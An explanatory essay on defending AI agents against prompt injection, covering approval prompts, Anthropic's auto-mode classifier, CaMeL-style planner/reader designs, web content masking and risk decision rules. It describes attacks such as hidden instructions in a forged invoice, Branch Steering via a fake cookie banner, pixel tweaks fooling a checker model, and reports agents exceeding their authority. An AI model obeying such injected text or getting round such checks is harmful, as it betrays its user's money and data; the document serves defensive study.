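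Showing people more information substantially reduced unsafe approvals. Stating the consequence has a less certain benefit, because after statistical adjustment the results are consistent with anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The study was small and exploratory. Its volunteers also had good reason to stay alert, since they made only 12 decisions and half of what they saw was unsafe. That may be why they did much better than Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. A real user's experience would be closer to the testers'.

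Older research on warnings has similar findings. Hossain and colleagues cite findings that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed apps, and that people accept consent boxes that look familiar. They also cite evidence that a warning's design makes a large difference. Watching a web agent work can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

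### The move towards fewer requests

Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. Its auto mode uses a classifier, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original reason was convenience, since users couldn't leave a long task running if the agent kept stopping for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

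By then Anthropic was also arguing that auto mode is safer than manual approval. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and it did no worse in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

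The prompt injection tests provide little evidence of how much the classifier helps. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, so this wasn't an adaptive test.

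The case for auto mode is strongest for the hundreds of small steps in a coding session. It is weaker for a weekly payment, because one approval request a week won't wear anyone out. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority, and Anthropic described it as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to those systems themselves. Michael and Roesner object that users have too little control over automatic reviewers, which were often the only alternative to constant requests in the agents they examined.

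### Measuring how much an agent can do without asking

Developers can also cut approval requests by working out which actions need them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent can do without asking the user while still following its security rules. The agents use information-flow control, in which ordinary software labels data by its source and who may see it, then checks the labels before each action. The agent needs the user's approval only for actions that fail this check.

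Let $v_i$ be the number of actions in task $i$ that need approval. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total over all the tasks the agent completes:

$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i\ \text{completed}} v_i.$$

The second measure, TCR@$k$, is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : i \text{ completed and } v_i \le k\,\}\bigr|.$$

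TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking anything. The table gives AgentDojo results for agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now an old model.

| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the labels fail the check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
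| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2 and FIDES's was 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). On WASP, which tests web agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, the agent that always asks averaged 1.0 to 3.65 approvals per task. Attacks diverted it from its task 14.6% to 61.1% of the time. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack on it succeeded.

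WASP's tasks were unusually suitable, because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers have written. An agent choosing a printer from its reviews has to read strangers' text, so it would still need to ask before buying.

Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user approves actions correctly and would stop any harmful one. Anthropic's testers suggest that this is optimistic. If users have limited attention, that is another reason to ask them for fewer approvals, since a user who gets two requests a day has more time for each than one who gets fifty.

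Prudentia avoids some approval requests by letting the user vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten things to do, she can vouch for the email once and let the agent do all ten. But she has to vouch for the whole email, including any text she can't see, which is much harder than checking a payment amount. If the email contains an attacker's text, the agent can then act on it without asking her again.

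### Payments, messages and page requests

A payment is a single event with an amount and a payee, so a user can check it even if she has never heard of prompt injection. If she expects to pay a marketplace $18, she can see that a $400 payment to an unfamiliar name is wrong. Payments are also rare enough for her to spend half a minute on each.

A message is harder to judge. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so the user can discover the problem only by learning what went into the file. An approval for a message therefore has to cover the text, the recipient, the attachments and where the attachments' contents came from.

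Hossain and colleagues' software tracks which files came from which, and detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. Turning these records into a readable request is hard when data has passed through several files. In such cases, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

Approval helps least with page requests. An agent may open dozens of pages for one task, and a hijacked agent can leak a card number through its choice of ordinary-looking addresses. If the user had to approve each visit, she would see nothing suspicious and would soon click "yes" out of habit.

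*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit form of oversight to each kind of action, which can differ between money transfers and messages. For private data, Kolluri and colleagues chose to ask users about individual actions instead of letting them clear data for release in general, because whether sharing is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets or code to an outside party, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Both policies depend on software recognising that data is about to leave. The ink buyer can check the address and payment on the final order screen, but she can't judge the pages the agent opened earlier.

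## Can a system stay safe when the model inside it is fooled?

A system can stay safe, within limits, if ordinary software decides which actions may follow from untrusted text. An attacker who controls the model that reads the text then can't make the system take actions the software doesn't allow, but can still supply false values and influence choices that the task leaves open. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a design like this for agents with clearly defined tools, such as a tool for sending email. Researchers have since adapted the idea to web pages, where it is harder and costs more.

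In security by design, the designer assumes that an attacker has already hijacked the model that reads untrusted content, then builds the rest of the system so that the hijack does little harm. Detectors and better training, by contrast, make a hijack less likely. But Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who say that such designs prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

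### A planner that never reads and a reader that can't act

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted content, which goes to a reader that has no tools. The reader's answers go into named slots, and the planner can refer to a slot without seeing what is in it.

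*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that DeepMind's researchers found in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can get the model that reads them to return a different address. The planner's steps then run exactly as written, and the document goes to the attacker.

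DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes the gap by keeping track of where each value came from:

1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which has to answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
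4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It then makes the call, refuses it, or asks the user.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks her agent to pay the invoice that her plumber emailed this morning. The planner might write this program:

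```
email   = find_email(sender="plumber", date="today")
invoice = ask_reader("account number and amount", email)
send_money(to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

An attacker has broken into the plumber's mailbox and sent the invoice from it. He has replaced the plumber's account number with his own and added hidden text telling AI assistants to forward the user's mail. The forwarding instruction fails because the program has no step that forwards anything, the planner never receives the email, and the reader has no tools. The account number is more dangerous because the program needs one to make the payment, so a system with only a planner and a reader would send the money to the attacker.

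CaMeL tags the email as untrusted, and the account number and amount inherit the tag. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a suitable rule for payments, which in simplified form is

$$\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted}).$$

A value is tainted if an untrusted source could have influenced it. The rule allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted, so the interpreter stops this one before any money moves.

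The interpreter would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because that account number comes from an email too. Software can trace a number to an email, but it can't verify that the number belongs to the plumber. The user would have to approve the payment, ideally after comparing the number with an old invoice or phoning the plumber.

If she has already saved the plumber as a payee, the planner can take his account number from her list and only the amount from the email. She could then relax the rule so that payments of up to $200 to saved payees don't need her approval. A forged invoice could still make her overpay, but by no more than $200, and the money would go to her plumber.

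CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it. Nikolaou and colleagues add an earlier check that examines the whole program before any tool runs and sends a faulty program back to the planner for repair. This earlier check covers 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies they tried to reproduce. The other six depend wholly or partly on facts that are known only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file.

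### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, the label-checking method behind FIDES and Prudentia. Let $u(x)$ be 1 if an untrusted source could have influenced the value $x$, and 0 if not. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people or websites allowed to read $x$. If the system computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$u(z) = \max(u(x),\, u(y)), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

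One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only those who may read every ingredient may read the result.

Kolluri and colleagues apply two rules to these labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead without approval only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision or the details that matter. An action that only sends data goes ahead without approval if nothing untrusted influenced it or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. For example, the agent can send a user's tax return to a new accountant because the instruction is hers. Once a stranger's email has influenced the agent, it can send the tax return without approval only to people already allowed to read it.

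Neither rule requires the software to recognise an injection. The labels also stay with the data if the attacker gets the reader to encode it, though encoding would defeat a filter that searches for card numbers.

CaMeL and FIDES differ in how much information the planner can receive. CaMeL fixes the program in advance, while FIDES lets the planner read a hidden value but then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted, which restricts what it can do next.

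The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor basis for the interpreter because features such as its error handling make it hard to track where information goes. For example, a program that crashes only when a secret has a certain value reveals something about the secret. The paper proposes using a language built for security instead.

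### What the protection costs on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark measures the trade-off between utility and security. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) defines AgentDojo's utility score as the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes, and its security score as the share of injection attempts the agent resists. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection, so 21 messaging tasks and 5 injections give 105 tests.

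The CaMeL paper claimed to have effectively solved AgentDojo. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reported only a "modest loss in utility". Kolluri and colleagues put the utility loss from such designs at up to 30%. They also report that, by design, no attacks succeed, assuming the labels are correct and the user refuses harmful requests.

A September 2026 rerun by Nikolaou and colleagues shows how the loss arises. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. In banking it completed only 6 of 16, and both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked another six. Some of those were probably payments like the invoice, where the details came from a document. The small model also contributed to the loss, because in 22 of the 97 tasks its program didn't do what the user had asked under either system.

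Kolluri and colleagues consider the usual comparison unfair. Earlier studies counted a task as failed if the protected agent needed approval for any step, but let the unprotected agent take the same steps without it. When the researchers allowed approvals for both, a basic agent completed as many tasks with label checks as without them. In the invoice example, the protection then only requires the user to answer one question about an account number.

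### Why web pages are harder

CaMeL's planner can write its program in advance because a tool such as "send money" always does the same thing. A browser agent clicks and types, and the same click can open a menu or delete an account, depending on what is under the pointer. The planner needs to see the page to choose the right click, which exposes it to the attacker's text.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CaMeL-NOVA, that still keeps the planner from seeing the screen. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. As the program runs, the reader describes the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is showing, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

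Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure allows five attempts at each task. Of the 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, it completed 62 with the defence in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on a single attempt. An agent can't make a payment five times and keep the best result, though a developer might generate several programs and choose one before running it. The quality of the planner mattered most, so newer models would probably do better.

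Planning only a rough outline in advance doesn't prevent prompt injection. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that an injection can still reach a model that chooses individual clicks while reading the page.

### Hiding strangers' text

Another approach is to show the agent the page without the parts that strangers wrote. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace those parts with placeholders such as "user comment". The agent can ask a reader about a hidden part, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, so no sentence from the attacker reaches the agent. In their tests, none of the attacks from a strengthened version of the WASP benchmark succeeded. *Prismata* (2026) describes a related system that removes whole categories of content that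 a task doesn't need, such as other users' posts when the task is to cancel a subscription.

Someone has to mark which parts of each site are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. On a marketplace, the operator would have to mark sellers' descriptions as well as reviews, because the paragraph in white text was in a description. The reader could then pass the ink buyer's agent the $18 price and the fact that the cartridge fits her printer, without exposing the agent to that paragraph.

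But a false number can also do harm. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fooled model by letting the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model read the attacker's text. Under these conditions, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks beat Untrusted Content Masking, because a false answer could still influence what the agent did next.

Their own system, SPIDES, adds trust and secrecy labels to the masking. Once the agent opens an untrusted value, it needs the user's approval for any click or form submission on a site where the user may have an account. On a simulated web of 28 sites, no attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5. The agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

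This is probably the strongest security result for a browser agent so far, but its assumptions are demanding. Site operators have to label their content correctly, and the user has to list the sites she trusts. SPIDES also needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The researchers assumed that the user always tells safe requests from unsafe ones, which most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to do.

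SPIDES also treats each website as a single reader, so it may fail to stop an agent from sending a customer's private details to another user of the same site, such as a seller.

### Writing the program before opening the site

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that removes the need for most clicks. Before Baya can use a website, a person has to build a documented list of operations for that site, such as "search products". A model then writes a program that uses only those operations and tests it on made-up data, without access to the live site. Separate software runs the program. If the program fails, the model gets an error message that must not contain any content from the site, and it can revise the program up to three times.

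Across 581 tasks on four simulated sites, Baya completed 77.8%. An ordinary agent with the same list of operations completed 66.7%, and one limited to the browser completed 55.1%. Better security therefore doesn't have to reduce task completion, at least once someone has built the list. Baya's lead over the better ordinary agent was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

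The table compares four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on the GitLab tasks. The cost and time columns are overall averages per task, so they don't all cover the same websites.

| Agent | GitLab tasks completed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only, no defence | 64.9% | $0.16 | 60 s |
| Browser and listed operations, no defence | 77.3% | $0.34 | 87 s |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 75.3% | $4.01 | 469 s |
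| Baya | 92.9% | $0.70 | 327 s |

Estimates of the cost of masking differ widely. Nikolić and colleagues measured an increase of at most 1.84 times, while the table implies that a masked agent costs about 25 times as much as a plain browser agent. Chow and colleagues allowed the masked agent 120 steps and the ordinary agents 30, which may explain part of the difference.

None of the 84 WASP attacks diverted Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% of attacks diverted the two ordinary agents. An agent counted as diverted if it took any step towards the attacker's goal. The ordinary agents reached that goal in one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, and only 5.6% of the time. WASP's attacks are evidently weak, so Baya's design is better evidence of its security than its WASP score. The attacks also covered only GitLab and a forum, not the simulated shop.

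Building the lists takes a lot of work. The forum's programming interface had 16 operations, enough for a third of the forum tasks, and the researchers had to write the rest. They concede that ordinary agents are still better for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration, and for tasks that span many sites. Comparing printers across a dozen unfamiliar shops is one such task.

Some requests don't fit the design. If a user asks her agent to do whatever her boss's email says, no program written before the agent opens the email can include the right steps. An earlier analysis found no such requests among the tasks in WebArena, the benchmark behind Baya's tests. Real users may well make such requests, since they don't have to define tasks precisely enough for a benchmark to score.

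### What an attacker can still do

When the planner writes the whole program in advance, an attacker can't add a step to it. He can still choose the values that come from untrusted text. If $P$ is the program and $V$ the set of values he could supply, the most the user can lose in one run is

$$W_P = \max_{v \in V} \text{loss}\bigl(P(v)\bigr).$$

If the program buys one black cartridge from the marketplace for at most $30, the user can lose no more than $30, even if an attacker completely fools the model that reads the listings. If the program instead pays whatever account is listed in an email, and no policy restricts the recipient or the amount, she can lose her whole balance. The design protects both programs equally from an attacker adding steps. It also makes it possible to calculate the worst-case loss, but the size of that loss depends on the program and its policies.

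An attacker can also steer the program into a branch he prefers, which Foerster and colleagues call Branch Steering. Their programs included a routine step for closing cookie banners, so they disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site while still following its program. Comparing the reader's answers with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack. Altering pixels in an advertisement also fooled a second model that checked the reader's answers.

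These attacks show the limits of separating the planner from the reader, but they don't test all of CaMeL. Foerster and colleagues left out its policies on where values may go, because it is hard to write a policy for a click at a point on the screen. They expect an attack on a bank transfer to be harder, since the attacker would have to fool the reader several times in a coordinated way.

Chow and colleagues likewise exclude cases where a seller tricks the agent into buying a counterfeit, because the user did ask it to buy something. A-VIP could only flag the same gap, where a seller's false claim leads to a valid purchase. A fooled reader model can also write a false summary, and the user may act on it herself.

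### Which products use such designs

It is unclear whether any consumer agent uses a complete design of this kind, but Google's Chrome has parts of one. According to Nikolić and colleagues, a model isolated from web content checks each of the agent's actions, and the browser restricts the agent to data from sites relevant to the task. Web pages can't pass instructions directly to this model, which is an advantage over a detector that reads the page. But the check still depends on a model's judgement, so it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that CaMeL's interpreter does.

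Zverev and colleagues write that most injection defences in use are still probabilistic. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that requiring users to write and maintain security policies is an obstacle to stronger designs. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through, so most shoppers would need good default settings.

Browser agents also need help from websites. Nikolić and colleagues see a precedent in OpenAI's request that site owners add accessibility tags so that the agent in ChatGPT Atlas can use their pages more reliably. Shops have an obvious reason to add those tags because they help the agent complete a purchase. A shop has less to gain from marking its sellers' descriptions as untrusted, at least until popular agents start to use such labels.

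## Which decision rules follow from an unsolved injection problem?

Nobody can guarantee that an agent will resist prompt injection, but someone still has to decide what it may do. Five possible rules are to abstain, to limit which abilities an agent can combine, to cap the possible loss, to weigh the expected loss against the benefit, and to trust a model as far as its test results justify. These rules lead to the same decision for some tasks, but to different decisions about whether an agent may pay for things unattended.

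### Abstain

Willison's rule is never to let one agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He aims it mainly at people who connect tools from several suppliers. Sellers of attack detectors often claim that their products catch about 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security because a motivated attacker will look for the other 5%. A user can apply his rule without knowing how often attacks succeed, but it prevents only data theft.

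Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology, went further in December 2025. Its analysts wrote that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future," according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include prompt injection but also expensive mistaken purchases, passwords lost to phishing sites, and employees who have the browser complete their security training for them. Solving prompt injection would therefore have addressed only some of Gartner's concerns.

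Dennis Xu, one of the analysts, repeated the advice in January 2026 in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, and a Japanese translation, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (2026), followed in February. Xu presents the ban as temporary. Xu says pilots should involve people who understand AI well and cover only low-risk tasks without sensitive data. The user should watch the browser and stop it if it behaves strangely.

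Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn this advice, but its later guidance on agents in general is less absolute. *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (Gartner, May 2026) criticises companies for treating agents as "either locked down or fully trusted". It predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. The two positions are compatible if AI browsers are still too immature for anything except a ban, but a company that banned every agent would be making the mistake Gartner criticises.

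A ban may also lead employees to use agents without the company's knowledge. A Gartner analyst quoted in ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* warns that restricting simple agents too much drives "shadow development", which the company doesn't control. Leland (2026), in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, describes unapproved AI as an added burden for security teams that already struggle to know which tools their colleagues use. His employer, Island, sells a browser for businesses and so stands to gain if companies choose an alternative to a ban. But the concern is reasonable, and a company can partly address it by offering employees a logged-out agent for research.

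Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) objects that banning browsers doesn't address the cause of the risks, which is the agent and its connection to the cloud. It is right about the cause, but this supports a wider restriction than a browser ban, because an agent in an email program can leak the same mailbox as an agent in a browser.

The main drawback of abstaining is losing work the agent could have done safely. Willison's version rules out much less of this work than Gartner's, because an agent without private data can still read the whole web.

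### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

- **Untrusted input:** the agent can process content that an attacker may have written.
- **Sensitive access:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **Power to act:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty history, the agent isn't allowed to work autonomously. Someone has to supervise it either by approving its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

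In Meta's examples, a research assistant can read any site and fill in forms if it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details has to ask before it books or pays, and can't open web addresses it composed itself. A coding agent can change a company's live systems unattended if software filters everything it reads according to who wrote it. An agent may also change capabilities during a session, for example by researching on the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It can't regain that ability later in the session, because any injection it picked up on the web is still in its history.

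Ordering printer ink involves all three properties. The marketplace contains strangers' text, the account holds a card and an address, and placing an order is an action. Splitting the task in two helps only a little. A logged-out agent can compare the offers, but the agent that places the order may have to reopen the seller's page, which still contains the hidden paragraph. Unless other software removes the seller's text, the buyer has to approve the order.

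In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft. But he noticed that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input with the power to act, even though an agent with that pair can do harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes any system that matters for the user's security, so an agent without it can act freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

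The reply works for payments. A wallet is a sensitive system, so an agent that reads strangers' text and can spend from a wallet has all three properties and needs supervision. But the reply depends on what counts as "sensitive", and the rule gives no threshold. Someone still has to decide whether a prepaid card with $30 on it qualifies.

Ayzenberg's definition also covers only the agent's own user. A hijacked agent with no logins could send spam through hundreds of contact forms, harming other people without breaking the rule. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam, agents' own mistakes, or false information in their answers.

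Supervision is the other weak point. Meta says users may blindly confirm a warning, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with a dangerous command. For background tasks, where asking a person is impractical, Meta hopes other models can eventually supervise. The decision would then depend on a model's judgement again, which the rule was meant to avoid. Willison still thinks the Rule of Two is the best practical advice while no defence is reliable.

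### Bounded loss

The Rule of Two treats a $30 card and a $6,000 account alike if both count as sensitive. A bounded-loss rule starts with the amount. The user assumes that an attacker will hijack the agent sooner or later and allows a task only if

$$W \le T,$$

where $W$ is the worst-case loss and $T$ is the most she could lose without serious hardship.

This follows closely from David C's advice on residual risk. When a model can use tools, he writes, the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The ink buyer can therefore imagine handing her card and her logged-in browser to a thief. If she couldn't accept the result, she should reduce the agent's permissions or not use it for the task. David C wants designers to focus on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to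 "stop" prompt injection.

He also passes on a stricter idea from a discussion on X, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An agent that has read a seller's page could then do only what the seller is allowed to do, so it couldn't order anything from the buyer's account. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that someone who made such a proposal admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

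Caps and budgets interfere less with an agent's work. *Bounded Agents* describes software that checks each request against the agent's remaining authority and its earlier actions. If an agent passes work to other agents, its limits pass down with the work, so an agent with a $100 budget can't give $100 to each of five helpers. In a test on 949 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and injections, this lowered utility (the share of tasks completed) by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. At least 99% of the checks took no more than about a quarter of a millisecond on an idle machine, so they added little delay.

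One objection is that the rule ignores probability. It would forbid a user from trusting an agent with $6,000 even if the chance of a hijack were one in a billion, a smaller risk than people take when they drive to a shop. It would also permit bad bargains, such as risking $100 on an easily hijacked model to save ten cents.

The second problem is real, so the user also needs to weigh the benefit. The first matters less in practice, because nobody can currently show that the chance is as low as one in a billion, and a cap enforced by software holds even if it is one in ten. Bearable losses can also add up, so $T$ should cover everything the agent could lose over a long period, such as a year, rather than a single task.

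Since the user usually can't calculate $W$ for private data, she can only keep back anything whose disclosure she couldn't bear.

### Expected loss

Let $b$ be the benefit of giving a task to the agent, $p$ the chance of a successful attack during the task, and $L$ the loss if one succeeds. An expected-loss rule accepts the task if

$$b > pL, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{b}{L}.$$

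Suppose the agent saves the user $5 worth of time on each task. If a successful attack would cost her $100, she breaks even when one task in 20 is successfully attacked. If it would cost her $6,000, as in the earlier bank account example, she breaks even at one task in 1,200.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) uses ordinary decision theory to argue that delegating to an imperfect agent can be rational. People rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, because the doctors' competence makes up for it. Similarly, it can make sense to delegate particular kinds of problem to an AI system even when full automation would be unwise. The argument fits an agent's mistakes better than it fits hijacks, because attackers can study an agent's faults and make them more harmful, a risk that the doctor example leaves out.

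$p$ is hard to estimate. In the earlier illustration, one page in a thousand contained an injection and 1% of injections worked. At those rates, a task that involves reading 20 pages would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hijacked. The table shows the expected loss at that chance, and the expected loss if malicious pages became ten times as common.

| Loss if an attack succeeds | Break-even chance for a $5 benefit | Expected loss at 1 in 5,000 | Expected loss at 1 in 500 |
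|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 20 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| $6,000 | 1 in 1,200 | $1.20 | $12.00 |

The decision is the same in both cases when $100 is at stake, but it reverses from one case to the other when $6,000 is. A low cap is therefore useful even to someone who accepts the expected-loss rule, because she can be badly wrong about $p$ and still decide correctly.

Current figures support the permissive side. Even if attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the browser succeeded 2.3% of the time, roughly the highest rate consistent with its test results, the $6,000 task would pass as long as fewer than one task in 28 encountered an attack. Injections on the open web seem to be far rarer than that, so a user with one of the best models who followed this rule today would probably gain more than they lost.

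She should be less confident about next year. Attackers choose which pages to write, and they have more reason to write them when agents hold more money. So $p$ depends partly on $L$, and the condition is really

$$b > p(L) \times L.$$

If millions of users raised their agents' limits because thefts are rare, theft would become more profitable and might become more common.

Testing can't easily show that successful attacks are rare enough to accept. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in 1,200 ends in a successful attack, a tester would need to run about 3,600 tasks in a row without a successful attack. Those tasks would also have to be representative of what attackers will do later, and no tester can ensure that.

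The break-even rate is also an average, which can hide the risk to an individual user. Over 1,200 tasks at that rate, the user saves time worth $6,000 and expects to lose $6,000 once. A bank with thousands of customers can treat those as equal, but a user who loses her savings in the first week can't pay her rent with the time she will save later.

A refund lowers $L$ for the user but shifts the cost to her bank. If each user counts only her own share of the cost, users as a group will accept more risk than is worthwhile.

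### Measured trust

Another approach is to give each model as much authority as its test results justify. Chen and colleagues recommended this for agents' spending.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a way to write such a rule. Let $R(a)$ be the severity of an action $a$, and $\alpha$ a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The agent may act alone if

$$\Pr(a \text{ is within its authority} \mid \text{evidence}) \ge \alpha\bigl(R(a)\bigr).$$

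The agent might, for example, need to be 90% sure before it puts a cartridge in the basket and 99.9% sure before it pays. It has to ask before taking an action at the limit of its authority. If an action exceeds that authority, the agent should do nothing or refer the matter to a person.

*DelegationBench* (2026) tests the judgement that this requires. It gives a model a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model has to choose whether to act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse, but it doesn't carry out the action. A high score would therefore show that a model can recognise the limits of its authority when asked, but not that it will respect them during a task. The models in Wu and colleagues' test recognised nearly all the scam sites when asked, yet agents running on them completed some of the scams.

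Companies can also vary an agent's authority by the kind of action. ITPro describes four levels proposed by Gartner, from lowest to highest: agents that only read data and report to one user, agents that draft or recommend, agents that act after a person approves each action, and agents that act alone within limits. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly argues that a system that recommends a firewall change needs different authority from one that makes the change. Companies could then use test results to decide which models may work at each level.

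A score measures a defence only against attacks that have already been tried. According to a chart that Willison reproduces, five of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had stopped every fixed attack. A rule that granted spending authority based on those results would have given the maximum to agents using any of the five.

Adaptive tests are better, and developers should repeat them whenever the model or the software around it changes. Even then, good scores are weak grounds for giving a model authority, though bad scores are sound grounds for withdrawing it. If a model pays a $3 fee on a fake library site, nobody should let it use a card unsupervised, but if it refuses, the tester has learned only that this attack failed. Test scores are more useful for predicting ordinary mistakes, because nobody is rewriting the shopping tasks to defeat the model.

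### Fraudsters fool people too

Card companies have never eliminated fraud, but people still shop online. The companies keep fraud affordable by blocking suspicious payments, refunding many victims and spreading the cost across everyone who uses cards. If a payment system can work well with some fraud, it seems unreasonable to demand that agents allow none.

On this view, the user should compare the agent with herself. If she would lose $p_h L_h$ on average when she shops alone and $p_a L_a$ when the agent does it, she should delegate whenever

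$$b > p_a L_a - p_h L_h.$$

The agent might even do better than she would, because it doesn't get tired or hurry, and models can be good at recognising scams. Willison, who is generally sceptical of browser agents, sees a real advantage in OpenAI being able to watch for attacks across all its users at once.

This argument shows that a risk above zero can be acceptable. It is a weaker case for giving agents broad authority, because cards work under conditions that agents may not meet.

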